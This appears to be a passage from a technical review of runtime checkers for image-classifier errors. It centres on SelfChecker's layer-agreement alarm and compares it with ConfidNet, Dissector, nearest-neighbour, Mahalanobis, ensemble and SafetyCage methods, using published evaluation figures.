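Kim and colleagues also provide evidence against relying on a single layer. They used surprise to distinguish ordinary test images from adversarial examples. In a digit classifier, the last hidden layer gave an AUROC of 38% against one type of attack, which is worse than guessing. Three earlier layers all gave more than 99%. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, the best layer depended on the attack. For one attack, AUROC rose from 63% at the first layer to nearly 100% at the last, and for another it peaked at 93% in an early layer and fell to 59% at the last. These results suggest that no fixed layer is a safe choice, although detecting adversarial examples is a different task from detecting ordinary errors.

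### Counting the layers that agree

To check a prediction $\hat y$, SelfChecker consults a set of layers chosen in advance for that predicted class, and calculates the share whose inferred class matches the prediction:

$$\delta = \frac{\text{number of selected layers that infer } \hat y}{\text{number of selected layers}}$$

Xiao and colleagues call $\delta$ the *confidence* of the prediction, though it is unrelated to softmax confidence. SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm unless a majority of the layers agree with the prediction.

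The paper is inconsistent about whether a tie among the selected layers raises an alarm. In the text, Xiao and colleagues define low confidence as $\delta$ below 0.5, but their algorithms also raise an alarm when $\delta$ is exactly 0.5. Ties can occur only if the number of selected layers is even. With two layers, the algorithms raise an alarm if either disagrees with the prediction, whereas the rule in the text requires both to disagree.

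Xiao and colleagues illustrate the process with a small digit classifier that has three convolutional layers. It mistakes a handwritten 6 for a 1. The inferred classes at its three layers are 1, 6 and 6, so two of the layers point to the right answer and the output doesn't. The same network correctly classifies a 3, for which the layers infer 3, 3 and 2. With three layers there are seven possible sets to consult, and the verdict depends on which one SelfChecker uses:

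| Layers consulted | Agreement for the 6 predicted as "1" | Agreement for the 3 predicted as "3" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 1: no alarm | 1 of 1: no alarm |
| Second | 0 of 1: alarm | 1 of 1: no alarm |
| Third | 0 of 1: alarm | 0 of 1: false alarm |
| First and second | 1 of 2: tie | 2 of 2: no alarm |
| First and third | 1 of 2: tie | 1 of 2: tie |
| Second and third | 0 of 2: alarm | 1 of 2: tie |
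| All three | 1 of 3: alarm | 2 of 3: no alarm |

Consulting all three layers, or only the second, gives the right verdict on both digits. The first layer alone misses the error, and the third alone raises a false alarm. The first and second layers together work only if a tie triggers an alarm, and the second and third together work only if a tie doesn't. The real system can use different sets of layers for predictions of "1" and predictions of "3".

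To show that agreement is informative in general, Xiao and colleagues tested whether it correlates with the prediction being correct. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, which describes the successor SelfChecker++, lists the results for 12 combinations of network and dataset. The largest p-value, for ResNet-20 on MNIST, is $3 \times 10^{-26}$, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But a p-value doesn't measure how strong a correlation is. If the test used 10,000 images, the size of each validation and test set, a correlation of only about 0.11 would produce that value.

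### Choosing the layers

SelfChecker chooses a set of layers for each class by trying every possible set on the validation images that the network assigned to that class, rightly or wrongly. For each set, it checks which images would trigger an alarm and computes the F1 score. It keeps the set with the highest score.

A network with $L$ layers has $2^L - 1$ non-empty sets of layers, which comes to 255 for the 8-layer ConvNet in the experiments, 65,535 for VGG-16 and 1,048,575 for ResNet-20. SelfChecker tries every set for every class. Testing a set takes little compute because SelfChecker has already stored the inferred classes and only has to count them. But each extra layer doubles the number of sets, and a 50-layer network would have about $10^{15}$, far too many to try.

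The search also relies on few errors. VGG-16 misclassifies 113 of the 10,000 test images in MNIST. If it does about as badly on the validation images, there are around 11 errors per predicted class with which to compare 65,535 sets. Many sets will produce identical alarms on so few errors, and the set that scores best may do so partly by luck. SelfChecker may therefore often end up with a worse set than it could have had, but this doesn't inflate the published results, because Xiao and colleagues measured them on separate test images.

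An experiment compared three ways of choosing layers to test whether the search was worthwhile. It used VGG-16 on FMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The randomly chosen sets had the same number of layers for each class as the selected ones. The network misclassified 625 of the 10,000 test images.

| Layers consulted | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | F1 |
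|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 280 | 482 | 37% | 40.37% |
| All 16 | 209 | 230 | 48% | 39.29% |
| Selected | 317 | 329 | 49% | 49.88% |

Selecting layers increased F1 by about ten points over either alternative. Compared with using all the layers, it caught 108 more errors but also raised 99 more false alarms.

With all 16 layers, SelfChecker missed 416 of the network's 625 errors, or two thirds. In those cases, most layers gave the same wrong answer as the network. Adding more layers doesn't add independent checks, because each layer works on the output of earlier ones and can inherit their mistakes. For example, a shirt that looks like a coat may resemble the training images of coats from the early layers onwards.

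Xiao and colleagues published only one other comparison, although they report similar results for the networks they left out. Selecting layers helped much less in this comparison, which used Chauffeur, a network that predicts steering angles for a self-driving car. Steering angles have no classes, so a layer counts against the prediction if its density is unusually low. F1 was 6.80% with random layers, 7.03% with all layers and 7.21% with selected layers. All three settings raised false alarms on more than 30% of the normal cases.

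### Cancelling and adding alarms

SelfChecker puts each provisional alarm through a second check, which Xiao and colleagues call *boosting*. (In machine learning, the word normally refers to an unrelated technique that combines many weak classifiers.) SelfChecker uses further sets of layers and weights, based on the validation images, to work out which class it would recommend in place of the network's prediction. If the recommended class matches the network's prediction, SelfChecker cancels the alarm.

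The check can also add an alarm when the selected layers support the prediction. SelfChecker then calculates a recommendation using layers chosen for that situation, and raises an alarm if it differs from the prediction. For the 6 that the network took for a 1, a recommendation of "1" would cancel the provisional alarm. Any other recommendation would confirm it, whether the correct "6" or a wrong one such as "7".

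Xiao and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-20:

| Dataset | Boosting | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | No | 402 | 323 | 55% | 55.41% |
| FMNIST | Yes | 376 | 91 | 81% | 63.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 2,571 | 930 | 73% | 78.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 2,468 | 493 | 83% | 82.14% |

On FMNIST, boosting reduced false alarms by 232 and correct alarms by 26. The trade-off was worse on CIFAR-100, where false alarms fell by 437 and correct ones by 103. These are net changes, so they don't show how many alarms boosting cancelled and how many it added.

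In the final results, boosting raised F1 for both networks from the layer-selection experiment, VGG-16 and Chauffeur. For VGG-16 on FMNIST, the published rates imply that boosting cut false alarms from 329 to about 81 and correct alarms from 317 to 293. F1 rose from 49.88% to 58.66%, nearly as large a gain as the one from layer selection. For Chauffeur, false alarms fell from 2,978 to about 376, while correct alarms fell only from 116 to 114. F1 rose from 7.21% to 37.25%, so boosting accounts for almost all of SelfChecker's performance there.

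A simpler way to reduce false alarms is to require more disagreement before raising one. Xiao and colleagues don't compare boosting with a stricter threshold on $\delta$, so it's unclear how much of the gain requires the second set of calculations. A threshold on $\delta$ would be coarse, though, because with three selected layers $\delta$ can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Softmax confidence varies continuously, so an operator can adjust its threshold in small steps until the number of false alarms is acceptable. A SelfChecker operator who wanted to catch more errors and would accept more false alarms would probably have to repeat the layer search with a criterion other than F1.

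### What SelfChecker requires

SelfChecker needs the activations of the network's hidden layers, so it can't check a classifier available only as an online service that returns labels or probabilities. It also needs the training images, or at least their recorded features, to fit the densities. Because kernel density estimation doesn't compress the examples into a short formula, SelfChecker must in principle compare a new input with every training image to evaluate the densities of all classes at one layer. For CIFAR-10, that means 40,000 comparisons per layer.

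The network must also have enough layers for their predictions to differ. Xiao and colleagues expect SelfChecker to be weaker on shallow networks, and their FMNIST results fit this: F1 was 56.33% for the 8-layer ConvNet, 58.66% for VGG-16 and 63.03% for the 20-layer ResNet. On MNIST, however, the SelfChecker++ paper reports 62.99% for ConvNet, 73.68% for VGG-16 and 54.24% for ResNet-20, so the deepest network scored lowest. ResNet-20 made only 54 errors on MNIST, and F1 tends to be lower when errors are rare. The three networks also differ in ways other than depth, so neither set of results isolates the effect of depth.

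The validation images must be separate from the training images, because the layer search needs errors and a network makes few errors on the images it was trained on. Each class also needs enough validation images. For CIFAR-100, Xiao and colleagues had only 100 per class, and the search had to use these to choose among more than a million sets of layers for ResNet-20.

Finally, the training and validation images must resemble the inputs the network receives in use. If those inputs are blurred and the blur changes the features at every layer, the densities no longer match them, and layers that were informative on sharp images may become less useful. In a preliminary experiment, Xiao and colleagues added slight random noise to the test images and found that SelfChecker performed about as well as before, but this covers only small changes. They present SelfChecker++ as a way to relax the requirement.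 It generates a cleaner version of any input that triggers an alarm, but uses it only to improve the alternative prediction. SelfChecker++ raises alarms using the same densities and layer sets as the original, so its alarms still depend on how well the training and validation images represent the new inputs.

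## Other ways to check a network's prediction

SelfChecker infers a class from how densely training examples surround an input's layer features. Other checkers use a second network's estimate of confidence, distances to training examples, the input image alone, or disagreement among several predictions. These methods use different information, so they can give different results for the same prediction.

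Suppose a digit classifier labels a blurred 7 as a 1 with a softmax confidence of 90%. An alarm that flags every prediction with confidence below 80% would miss this error. The other methods' scores for this image, given below, are hypothetical but plausible for each method.

### Learning to estimate confidence

ConfidNet, a method by Corbière and colleagues, trains a second network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. For the blurred 7, the classifier's highest probability is 90%, but the probability of "7" might be only 6%. If the true class's probability is above 1/2, the prediction must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the prediction must be wrong, because the top class always has at least 1/K. Right and wrong predictions can overlap only between those two values, and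 Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap in practice.

The true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so ConfidNet has to estimate its probability from the classifier's features. Training starts with a finished classifier, whose weights stay frozen. ConfidNet adds five fully connected layers on top of the penultimate layer's features, ending in a single output $\hat c(x)$ between 0 and 1. It then learns to minimise

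$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat c(x_i) - p_{y_i}(x_i)\right)^2$$

where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class $y_i$ of training image $x_i$. In an optional last step, developers fine-tune a copy of the classifier's earlier layers for this task. The original classifier stays as it was, so its predictions don't change. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) reports that making the confidence network deeper brought no improvement.

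ConfidNet's main difficulty is that it has few errors to learn from. Corbière and colleagues' VGG-16 classified 95.6% of its CIFAR-100 training images correctly, but only 66.0% of the validation images. ConfidNet therefore trains mostly on correct predictions, and errors are even rarer on easier datasets.

Training ConfidNet on held-out images doesn't necessarily help. Holding out a tenth of MNIST's training set gives 6,000 images, and a network with accuracy above 97% misclassifies fewer than 180 of them. For one MNIST network, switching to held-out images cut the precision of the alarms, averaged over the possible shares of errors caught, from 57% to 33%. On CIFAR-100, where errors are common, the switch raised this average slightly, from 73.7% to 73.9%.

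The scarcity of errors may also explain why the true-class probability is a better target than a "right" or "wrong" label. All correct predictions get the same label, but their true-class probabilities can range, for example, from 0.55 to 0.99, so correct predictions also provide some information about doubt. On CIFAR-10, training on right-or-wrong labels instead lowered the average precision from 49.9% to 48.0%.

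ConfidNet can inherit the classifier's mistakes because it starts from the same features. If blurring gives the 7 nearly the same features as a clear 1, ConfidNet might estimate a true-class probability of 85%, and the system would accept the wrong answer.

### Attaching classifiers to hidden layers

Dissector checks whether the hidden layers steadily support the final prediction. As Kaya and colleagues did in their study of overthinking, it attaches small classifiers to several hidden layers and trains them without changing the original network. For each new input, it compares the class probabilities from these classifiers with the network's prediction. Weiss and Tonella describe Dissector as predicting an error from disagreement between the layers' classifications.

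At each layer, the support for the prediction is

$$\frac{p_{\text{predicted}}}{p_{\text{predicted}} + p_{\text{rival}}}$$

where the rival is the most probable other class at that layer. A value of 50% is a tie. Dissector combines these values in a weighted average that gives later layers more weight.

For the blurred 7, suppose the first attached classifier gives "1" a probability of 30% and "7" 60%, the second gives both 45%, and the third gives "1" 80% and "7" 10%. The support for "1" is 33%, 50% and 89%. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the average is 67%. A clear 1 would probably score close to 100% at every layer, so a threshold of 80% would flag the blurred 7 and accept the clear 1.

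Dissector and SelfChecker both look for disagreement between layers, but Dissector uses trained classifiers and considers how strongly each one supports the prediction. SelfChecker considers only whether a layer's inferred class matches the prediction, though it can choose different layers for each class. Both methods miss an error if all the layers make the same mistake. Dissector can also raise false alarms on difficult images that only the later layers classify correctly.

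### Measuring distance to training examples

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look up the training images most similar to a new input at every layer. In their experiments, they retrieve 75 neighbours per layer. For each candidate label $j$, the method counts the neighbours with a different label:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{l} \left(\text{neighbours of } x \text{ at layer } l \text{ whose label is not } j\right)$$

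A high count means the training data give little support to that label. To judge whether a count is high, the method computes the same count for several hundred held-out images, using their true labels. The label's p-value is the share of these images whose count is at least as high as the new input's. The method predicts the label with the largest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's *credibility*.

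With three layers, the blurred 7 has 225 neighbours. Suppose 115 are 1s, 95 are 7s and 15 are other digits. The count against "1" is then 110, and against "7" it is 130. If 3% of the held-out images have a count of 110 or more, and 2% have a count of 130 or more, the method predicts "1" with a credibility of 3%. The prediction is still wrong, but its low credibility would trigger an alarm.

Papernot and McDaniel report credibility below 10% on rotated images and images from unknown classes, where softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%. However, a credibility threshold also causes false alarms on familiar images. Because the held-out images come from the same distribution as the familiar ones, a threshold of 10% can reject up to about 10% of familiar images, even if the classifier makes hardly any errors.

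An advantage of this method is that a person can inspect the neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel also used it to find errors in the datasets, by looking for images with high credibility for a label other than the recorded one. One such image was a handwritten 4 recorded as a 9.

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simpler check, the *trust score*. The score is the distance from the input to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance from the input to the predicted class. A score below 1 means that the input is closer to another class than to the predicted one.

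Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't show how far the image is from both classes. If the blurred 7 is at a distance of 6 from the 1s and 12 from the 7s, its trust score is 2, the same as for an image at distances of 1 and 2. A threshold of 1.5 would accept both predictions. Corbière and colleagues add that distances become less meaningful in spaces with many dimensions. This may explain why the trust score did better than softmax confidence on one MNIST network but worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

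### Mahalanobis distance

*Mahalanobis distance* replaces the individual training images with a summary of each class. For class $c$, with mean feature vector $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, the squared distance of features $v$ is

$$D_c^2(v) = (v - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma_c^{-1} (v - \mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix records how much each unit varies and which units vary together. Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80. The second distance is much larger because it is unusual for one unit to be high while the other is low.

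*SafetyCage* (Johnsen and Remonato, 2024) uses this distance to check predictions. It records units' values before ReLU sets the negative ones to 0, using only training images that the network classified correctly. For a new input, it measures the distance to the predicted class and converts it into a p-value, the probability that a correctly classified image of that class would be at least as far away. It raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen threshold.

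If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, the p-value can be computed from the chi-squared distribution. This assumption failed badly in Johnsen and Remonato's test on MNIST, where a 5% threshold flagged 23% of correct predictions instead of about 5%. They had to lower the threshold to about $2 \times 10^{-11}$ to reduce false alarms to 5.4%. Computing the p-value from the distances recorded in training avoids the assumption, and a 5% threshold then flagged about 5% of correct predictions.

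With the lowered threshold, the checker caught 117 of the network's 196 errors (60%). It also raised 526 false alarms, so only 18% of its alarms were right. The method did about as well as random guessing when Johnsen and Remonato tried it on a CIFAR-10 network with 49% accuracy. In that network, the features of right and wrong predictions overlapped almost completely, so being close to the predicted class did not indicate that a prediction was correct.

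Many versions of the method measure the distance to the nearest class instead of the predicted one. This distance is better suited to finding unusual images than to finding errors. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) tests such a version on a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100. For separating photographs of places from CIFAR-100 images, this version had an AUROC of 97%, compared with 84% for softmax confidence. But for separating wrong predictions from right ones, its AUROC was 72%, compared with 90% for softmax confidence.

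The blurred 7 would probably trigger an alarm if blurring produced an unusual combination of activations. If blurring moved the features close to the average features of a 1, the Mahalanobis distance would be small and the checker would accept the wrong prediction.

### Checking the range of activations

*Abstraction-based monitors* use a simpler description of the training data. The most basic version records the lowest and highest activation of each unit over the training images of each class. It raises an alarm if any activation for a new input falls outside the recorded range for the predicted class. The traffic-sign monitor of Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka records only which units were on and which were off. It raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from every recorded pattern in more than a set number of units.

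The false alarm rate of a range monitor depends on the number of units and training images. If a new image comes from the same distribution as $n$ training images, the chance that a given unit's value falls outside its training range is at most $2/(n+1)$. With 64 units, the chance that at least one value falls outside its range is at most $128/(n+1)$, or 2.6% with 5,000 training images and 26% with 500. These bounds ignore the fact that the network learned from the training images, so real rates may be higher. More training images reduce false alarms but also widen the ranges, and a single unusual image can widen a range enough that the monitor misses errors.

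Range monitors also don't account for how units vary together. If both units in the Mahalanobis example have a recorded range of −3 to 3, the monitor accepts both (2, 2) and (2, −2). It might well accept the blurred 7 too, since blurring weakens edges and may make activations less extreme.

### Reconstructing the input

SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving cars, uses only the input. Its *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them, trains only on normal driving images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones poorly. The alarm score is the reconstruction error, for example the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. SelfOracle fits a probability distribution to the errors on normal images and uses it to set a threshold with an acceptable rate of false alarms.

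SelfOracle needs neither labels nor access to the classifier, but it ignores the classifier's prediction. If two classifiers disagree about the same image, SelfOracle accepts both predictions or rejects both, although at least one of them is wrong. It would not raise an alarm on a figure halfway between a 1 and a 4 if the autoencoder can rebuild it accurately. A blurred digit may be easier to rebuild than a sharp one because it has less fine detail, so SelfOracle could accept the blurred 7.

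SelfOracle is meant to predict when a car will misbehave, such as by leaving its lane. Weiss and Tonella note that researchers usually evaluate checkers only on how well they detect the network's errors, even though the purpose is to prevent failures of the whole system. One slightly wrong steering angle may do no harm, but a series of them could take the car off the road.

### Comparing several predictions

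An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately for the same task, starting from different random weights. The system averages their class probabilities, predicts the class with the highest average, and uses that average as the confidence. Another measure of uncertainty is the share of networks whose own prediction differs from the ensemble's.

Suppose five networks assign the blurred 7 probabilities of 90%, 85%, 75%, 20% and 15% of being a "1", and the last two predict "7". The average for "1" is 57%, so the ensemble still gives the wrong answer, but it would raise an alarm if the threshold were 80%. The method fails when the networks make the same mistake, which is likely if they have all learned from the same sharp images.

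Jaeger and colleagues used *dropout sampling*, which runs a network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off, to separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. The method relies on dropout layers, which many networks already include to reduce overfitting and normally use only during training. All the runs use the same trained weights, so they may differ less than separately trained networks would. For the blurred 7, every run might predict "1", with an average probability of 86%, and the system would accept that prediction.

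The way a method combines the runs also matters. Corbière and colleagues show two pictures of house numbers for which dropout sampling gives nearly the same *entropy*, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the classes. The network was wrong about the first and right about the second. ConfidNet scored them 0.45 and 0.89, and the ordinary softmax confidences were 0.60 and 0.82, so both methods ranked the correct prediction higher. The example is a reason to be careful with entropy, but it doesn't show that ConfidNet is better than softmax confidence.

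### Cost and access

| Method | Preparation | Extra work per input | Access to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | Train a small network, and optionally fine-tune a copy of the classifier's earlier layers | Run the small network, and the copy if there is one | Features of a late layer |
| Dissector | Train a small classifier for each chosen layer | Run these classifiers | Features of several layers |
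| Deep k-nearest neighbours | Store the features of every training image | Search for neighbours at each layer | Features of every layer |
| Trust score | Store the training examples | Search for the nearest examples of each class | None if it compares raw inputs, otherwise features |
| Mahalanobis distance | Compute a mean and covariance matrix per class | A few matrix operations | Features of one or more layers |
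| Range monitor | Record the ranges for each class | One range check per unit | Features of one or more layers |
| Autoencoder | Train a second network without labels | Run the second network | None |
| Ensemble | Train several full networks | Run every network | Outputs only |
| Dropout sampling | None if the network already has dropout layers | Run the network many times | Control over the dropout layers |

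These methods' storage needs can differ by orders of magnitude. For a layer with 128 units and a class with 6,000 training images, a nearest-neighbour method stores 768,000 numbers. Mahalanobis distance needs 8,384, of which 128 are the mean and 8,256 are the distinct entries of the covariance matrix. Corbière and colleagues applied the trust score to road scenes in which every pixel has a label. Every training pixel was a potential neighbour, so they had to discard most of the pixels to make the computation feasible.

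Training an ensemble takes a lot of computation, while dropout sampling takes a lot mainly when the network is in use. Weiss and Tonella tested ensembles of up to 50 networks and up to 100 dropout runs per input. A system can save time by doing the runs in parallel, but a small device may not have enough computing power for that.

### Methods in recent use

Several of the older methods are still used, often as parts of newer systems or as baselines. Capelli and colleagues compare their method with Mahalanobis distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) tests dropout sampling and finds a trade-off that depends on the number of classes. In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (2026), Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues present SPROUT, a monitor that combines many uncertainty measures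 into a single decision to accept or reject a prediction. It needs no access to the classifier's internals, and they tested it on 35 datasets of images and tables.

SPARDACUS, a newer SafetyCage detector, uses Wasserstein distance instead of Mahalanobis distance and learns from both right and wrong predictions (Johnsen, Remonato and colleagues, 2025, *SPARDACUS SafetyCage*). For each class and layer, it finds the direction in feature space along which these two groups differ most. The *Wasserstein distance* between them is the smallest average shift that would turn one group's values into the other's. The detector projects a new input onto this direction to get a single number, from which it computes p-values to accept or reject the prediction.

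In their experiments, the output layer was the most useful for detecting errors, and adding earlier layers didn't necessarily help. This is evidence that hidden layers don't always add useful information, as SelfChecker's design might suggest they do, but it covers only the networks and datasets tested.

*How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors* (Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, 2025) extends the name SafetyCage to a complete procedure, in which the detector is interchangeable. First, developers train a detector on labelled data that the classifier did not train on. They then choose the alarm threshold that maximises the *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

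$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of errors caught, $FN$ the number missed, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $TN$ the number of correct predictions accepted. A perfect detector scores 1, and random alarms score about 0. On MNIST, the Mahalanobis checker caught 117 errors, missed 79, raised 526 false alarms and accepted 9,278 correct predictions, which gives a coefficient of 0.31. Unlike F1, the coefficient takes into account the correct predictions that the checker accepts.

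Weiss and Tonella object to choosing thresholds this way because the errors available during development may not represent those that occur in use. They argue that developers should set the threshold only by the rate of false alarms they can tolerate. The objection applies equally to SelfChecker, which chooses its layers by their F1 score on validation images. Still, a limit on false alarms doesn't show how many errors the checker will catch, so developers need some labelled errors to find out whether it is worth using.

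The detector checks each prediction, and if it raises an alarm, SafetyCage gives the user material to investigate the case. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues demonstrate this with a digit classifier that mistook a 9 for a 5. SPARDACUS flagged the prediction, and the system retrieved the five most similar training images that the network had also wrongly labelled as 5. These images could help a person recognise a recurring mistake. But the system searches only among past errors, so it would also show five errors after a false alarm on a genuine 5. Showing the most similar correctly labelled 5s as well would make the comparison fairer.

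The other two demonstrations use different data and detectors. For a model that predicts heart disease from patient records, the system identified a flagged patient's age as unusual. For a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, it rewrote a flagged review ten times, and the prediction changed for seven of the rewrites. This suggests that the prediction is unstable, provided the rewrites keep the original meaning. The only published rewrite is much shorter than the original and opens with the negative verdict, so it may be easier to classify.

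The detectors' Matthews coefficients were 0.48 for digits, 0.45 for heart disease and 0.38 for film reviews, all well above chance but far from a perfect 1. The demonstrations don't test whether the extra material helps people make better decisions.

Capelli and colleagues' method, MACS, compares an input's pattern across the layers with a typical pattern for the predicted class. At each selected layer, it compresses the features and measures how strongly they belong to each of several clusters found in the training data. It then uses the labels of the training images in those clusters to estimate a probability for each class. Together, the estimates from all the selected layers form a map of how the classification develops through the network. MACS builds a reference map for each class from training images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence. Its score is the cosine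 similarity between the new input's map and the reference map for the predicted class.

A disagreement in an early layer therefore doesn't always cause an alarm. If correctly classified 1s usually resemble 7s in the early layers, the reference map for "1" includes that resemblance, and MACS lowers the score only for departures from the usual pattern. With VGG-16 on familiar CIFAR-100 images, MACS was still worse than softmax confidence at separating errors from correct predictions, with an AUROC of 83% against 87%. At thresholds that accepted 95% of the correct predictions, MACS did slightly better, accepting 63% of the errors compared with 65% for softmax confidence.

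## How accurate SelfChecker's alarms are on familiar and on deviating inputs

SelfChecker caught about three fifths of the errors that its designers' networks made on familiar images and raised few false alarms. But it did only a little better than guessing on images that members of the same team had blurred, brightened or otherwise changed.

### The original tests

Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-layer ConvNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on MNIST, FMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and published results for ten of the twelve network-dataset pairings. For each pairing, they used 40,000 or 50,000 training images to fit the densities, 10,000 validation images to choose the layers and 10,000 test images to measure the alarms. They ran every experiment three times and averaged the results.

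The competitors were ConfidNet, Dissector and SelfOracle. The averages over the ten pairings were as follows, with false alarms as a share of correct predictions:

| Checker | Errors caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 60.56% | 2.04% | 68.07% |
| ConfidNet | 54.30% | 4.00% | 59.30% |
| Dissector | 60.13% | 7.72% | 57.83% |
| SelfOracle | 10.65% | 5.31% | 10.25% |

SelfChecker outperforms Dissector almost entirely by raising fewer false alarms. Dissector caught nearly the same share of errors but flagged almost four times as many correct predictions. SelfOracle's low score is weak evidence of its quality, because its developers built it for video from self-driving cars. Xiao and colleagues also kept its threshold fixed but tuned those of ConfidNet and Dissector on the validation images to maximise F1.

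Results varied widely between pairings:

| Dataset | Network | Errors in 10,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | F1 | Best competitor's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvNet | 64 | 62.50% | 0.23% | 62.99% | 61.42% |
| MNIST | VGG-16 | 113 | 74.34% | 0.31% | 73.68% | 69.37% |
| FMNIST | ConvNet | 787 | 41.55% | 0.51% | 56.33% | 51.99% |
| FMNIST | VGG-16 | 625 | 46.88% | 0.86% | 58.66% | 54.86% |
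| FMNIST | ResNet-20 | 726 | 51.79% | 0.98% | 63.03% | 58.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 1,955 | 61.89% | 2.04% | 72.69% | 69.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 783 | 49.30% | 1.16% | 60.50% | 52.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 792 | 52.15% | 0.64% | 65.35% | 61.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 3,321 | 84.22% | 6.57% | 85.31% | 74.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 3,048 | 80.97% | 7.09% | 82.14% | 66.96% |

The share of errors caught ranges from 41.55% to 84.22%, and in half of the pairings it is between 42% and 52%. The two CIFAR-100 networks raise the average considerably. Without them, SelfChecker caught 55% of errors and raised false alarms on 0.8% of correct predictions. One likely reason is that SelfChecker chooses its layers by F1 score. When a third of the predictions are wrong, a set of layers that raises many alarms can still score well.

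SelfChecker had the highest F1 in all ten pairings, though sometimes by a small margin. For ConvNet on MNIST, the published rates correspond to 40 errors caught and 23 false alarms, compared with 39 and 24 for Dissector. SelfChecker's average F1 was 8.77 points higher than ConfidNet's, but its median lead over the best competitor in each pairing was about half that, at 4.3 points. The lead was largest on CIFAR-100. With VGG-16 on that dataset, SelfChecker caught 2,797 errors and raised 439 false alarms, while ConfidNet caught 2,597 and raised 1,080.

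In four pairings, Dissector caught more errors than SelfChecker. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it caught 35 more but raised 305 more false alarms. SelfChecker has the higher F1 score here, but an operator for whom a missed error would do serious harm might prefer Dissector. The comparison also depends on how well Xiao and colleagues rebuilt Dissector. Its developers hadn't published how to construct the attached classifiers for each network, so Xiao and colleagues wrote that part themselves. They report that their version separated inputs about as well as the original.

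Xiao and colleagues didn't compare SelfChecker with a plain threshold on softmax confidence. They could have tuned one on the same validation images with almost no extra work, since the classifier already outputs the scores. Softmax confidence is often hard to beat in broad benchmarks. SelfChecker beat the three more elaborate checkers in the tests, but the results don't show whether it would also beat this simplest one.

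### Why SelfChecker++ has different averages

SelfChecker++ uses the same alarm as SelfChecker, but its averages differ because the later paper includes two pairings that the first left out. Xiao and colleagues report that SelfChecker++ caught 63.10% of errors and raised false alarms on 5.77% of correct predictions, with an F1 of 67.92%. The results for the original ten pairings are identical in both papers.

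One of these is ResNet-20 on MNIST, where the checker caught 32 of 54 errors and raised false alarms on 0.32% of correct predictions. The other is ConvNet on CIFAR-100, where the network was right only 44% of the time. The checker caught 92.32% of its errors but also flagged 48.46% of its correct predictions, raising an alarm on about 7,300 of the 10,000 images.

SelfChecker++'s F1 for that network was 80.12%, the third highest of the twelve. But raising an alarm on every prediction would have scored 71.8%, because more than half of the predictions were wrong. Dissector's F1 was slightly lower, at 77.94%. The two would suit different uses, because SelfChecker++ accepted about 2,700 predictions, of which 16% were wrong, while Dissector accepted about 5,090, of which 29% were wrong.

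### Checking time

On a desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card, SelfChecker took an average of 35 milliseconds to check an image (26 for ConvNet, 36 for VGG-16 and 43 for ResNet-20). Dissector averaged 50 milliseconds. ConfidNet and SelfOracle took one or two milliseconds because each just runs a second network. A softmax threshold would add almost no time.

Xiao and colleagues consider SelfChecker fast enough for medical diagnosis from images or for airport security screening, but not for driving. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces a new one every 33 milliseconds. For two steering networks, SelfChecker took 63 and 68 milliseconds, partly because it analyses 32 frames before raising an alarm. The researchers plan to evaluate the densities of different classes in parallel, which could at best divide the time by the number of classes.

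SelfChecker++ takes longer when it raises an alarm, because it then searches for a replacement image. The total time was 68 milliseconds for ConvNet, 180 for VGG-16 and 259 for ResNet-20. If alarms are rare, the average time is much lower. VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 triggered an alarm on about 5% of images, so its average would be around 43 milliseconds per image.

### Tests by other researchers

Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative outside test, reported in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*. They tested SelfChecker on twelve networks of their own, three each for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class selection from ImageNet, and repeated every test 30 times. On average, SelfChecker caught 83% of the errors and raised false alarms on 24% of the correct predictions, compared with 61% and 2% in the original evaluation,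 but the average F1 was almost the same, at 70% compared with 68%.

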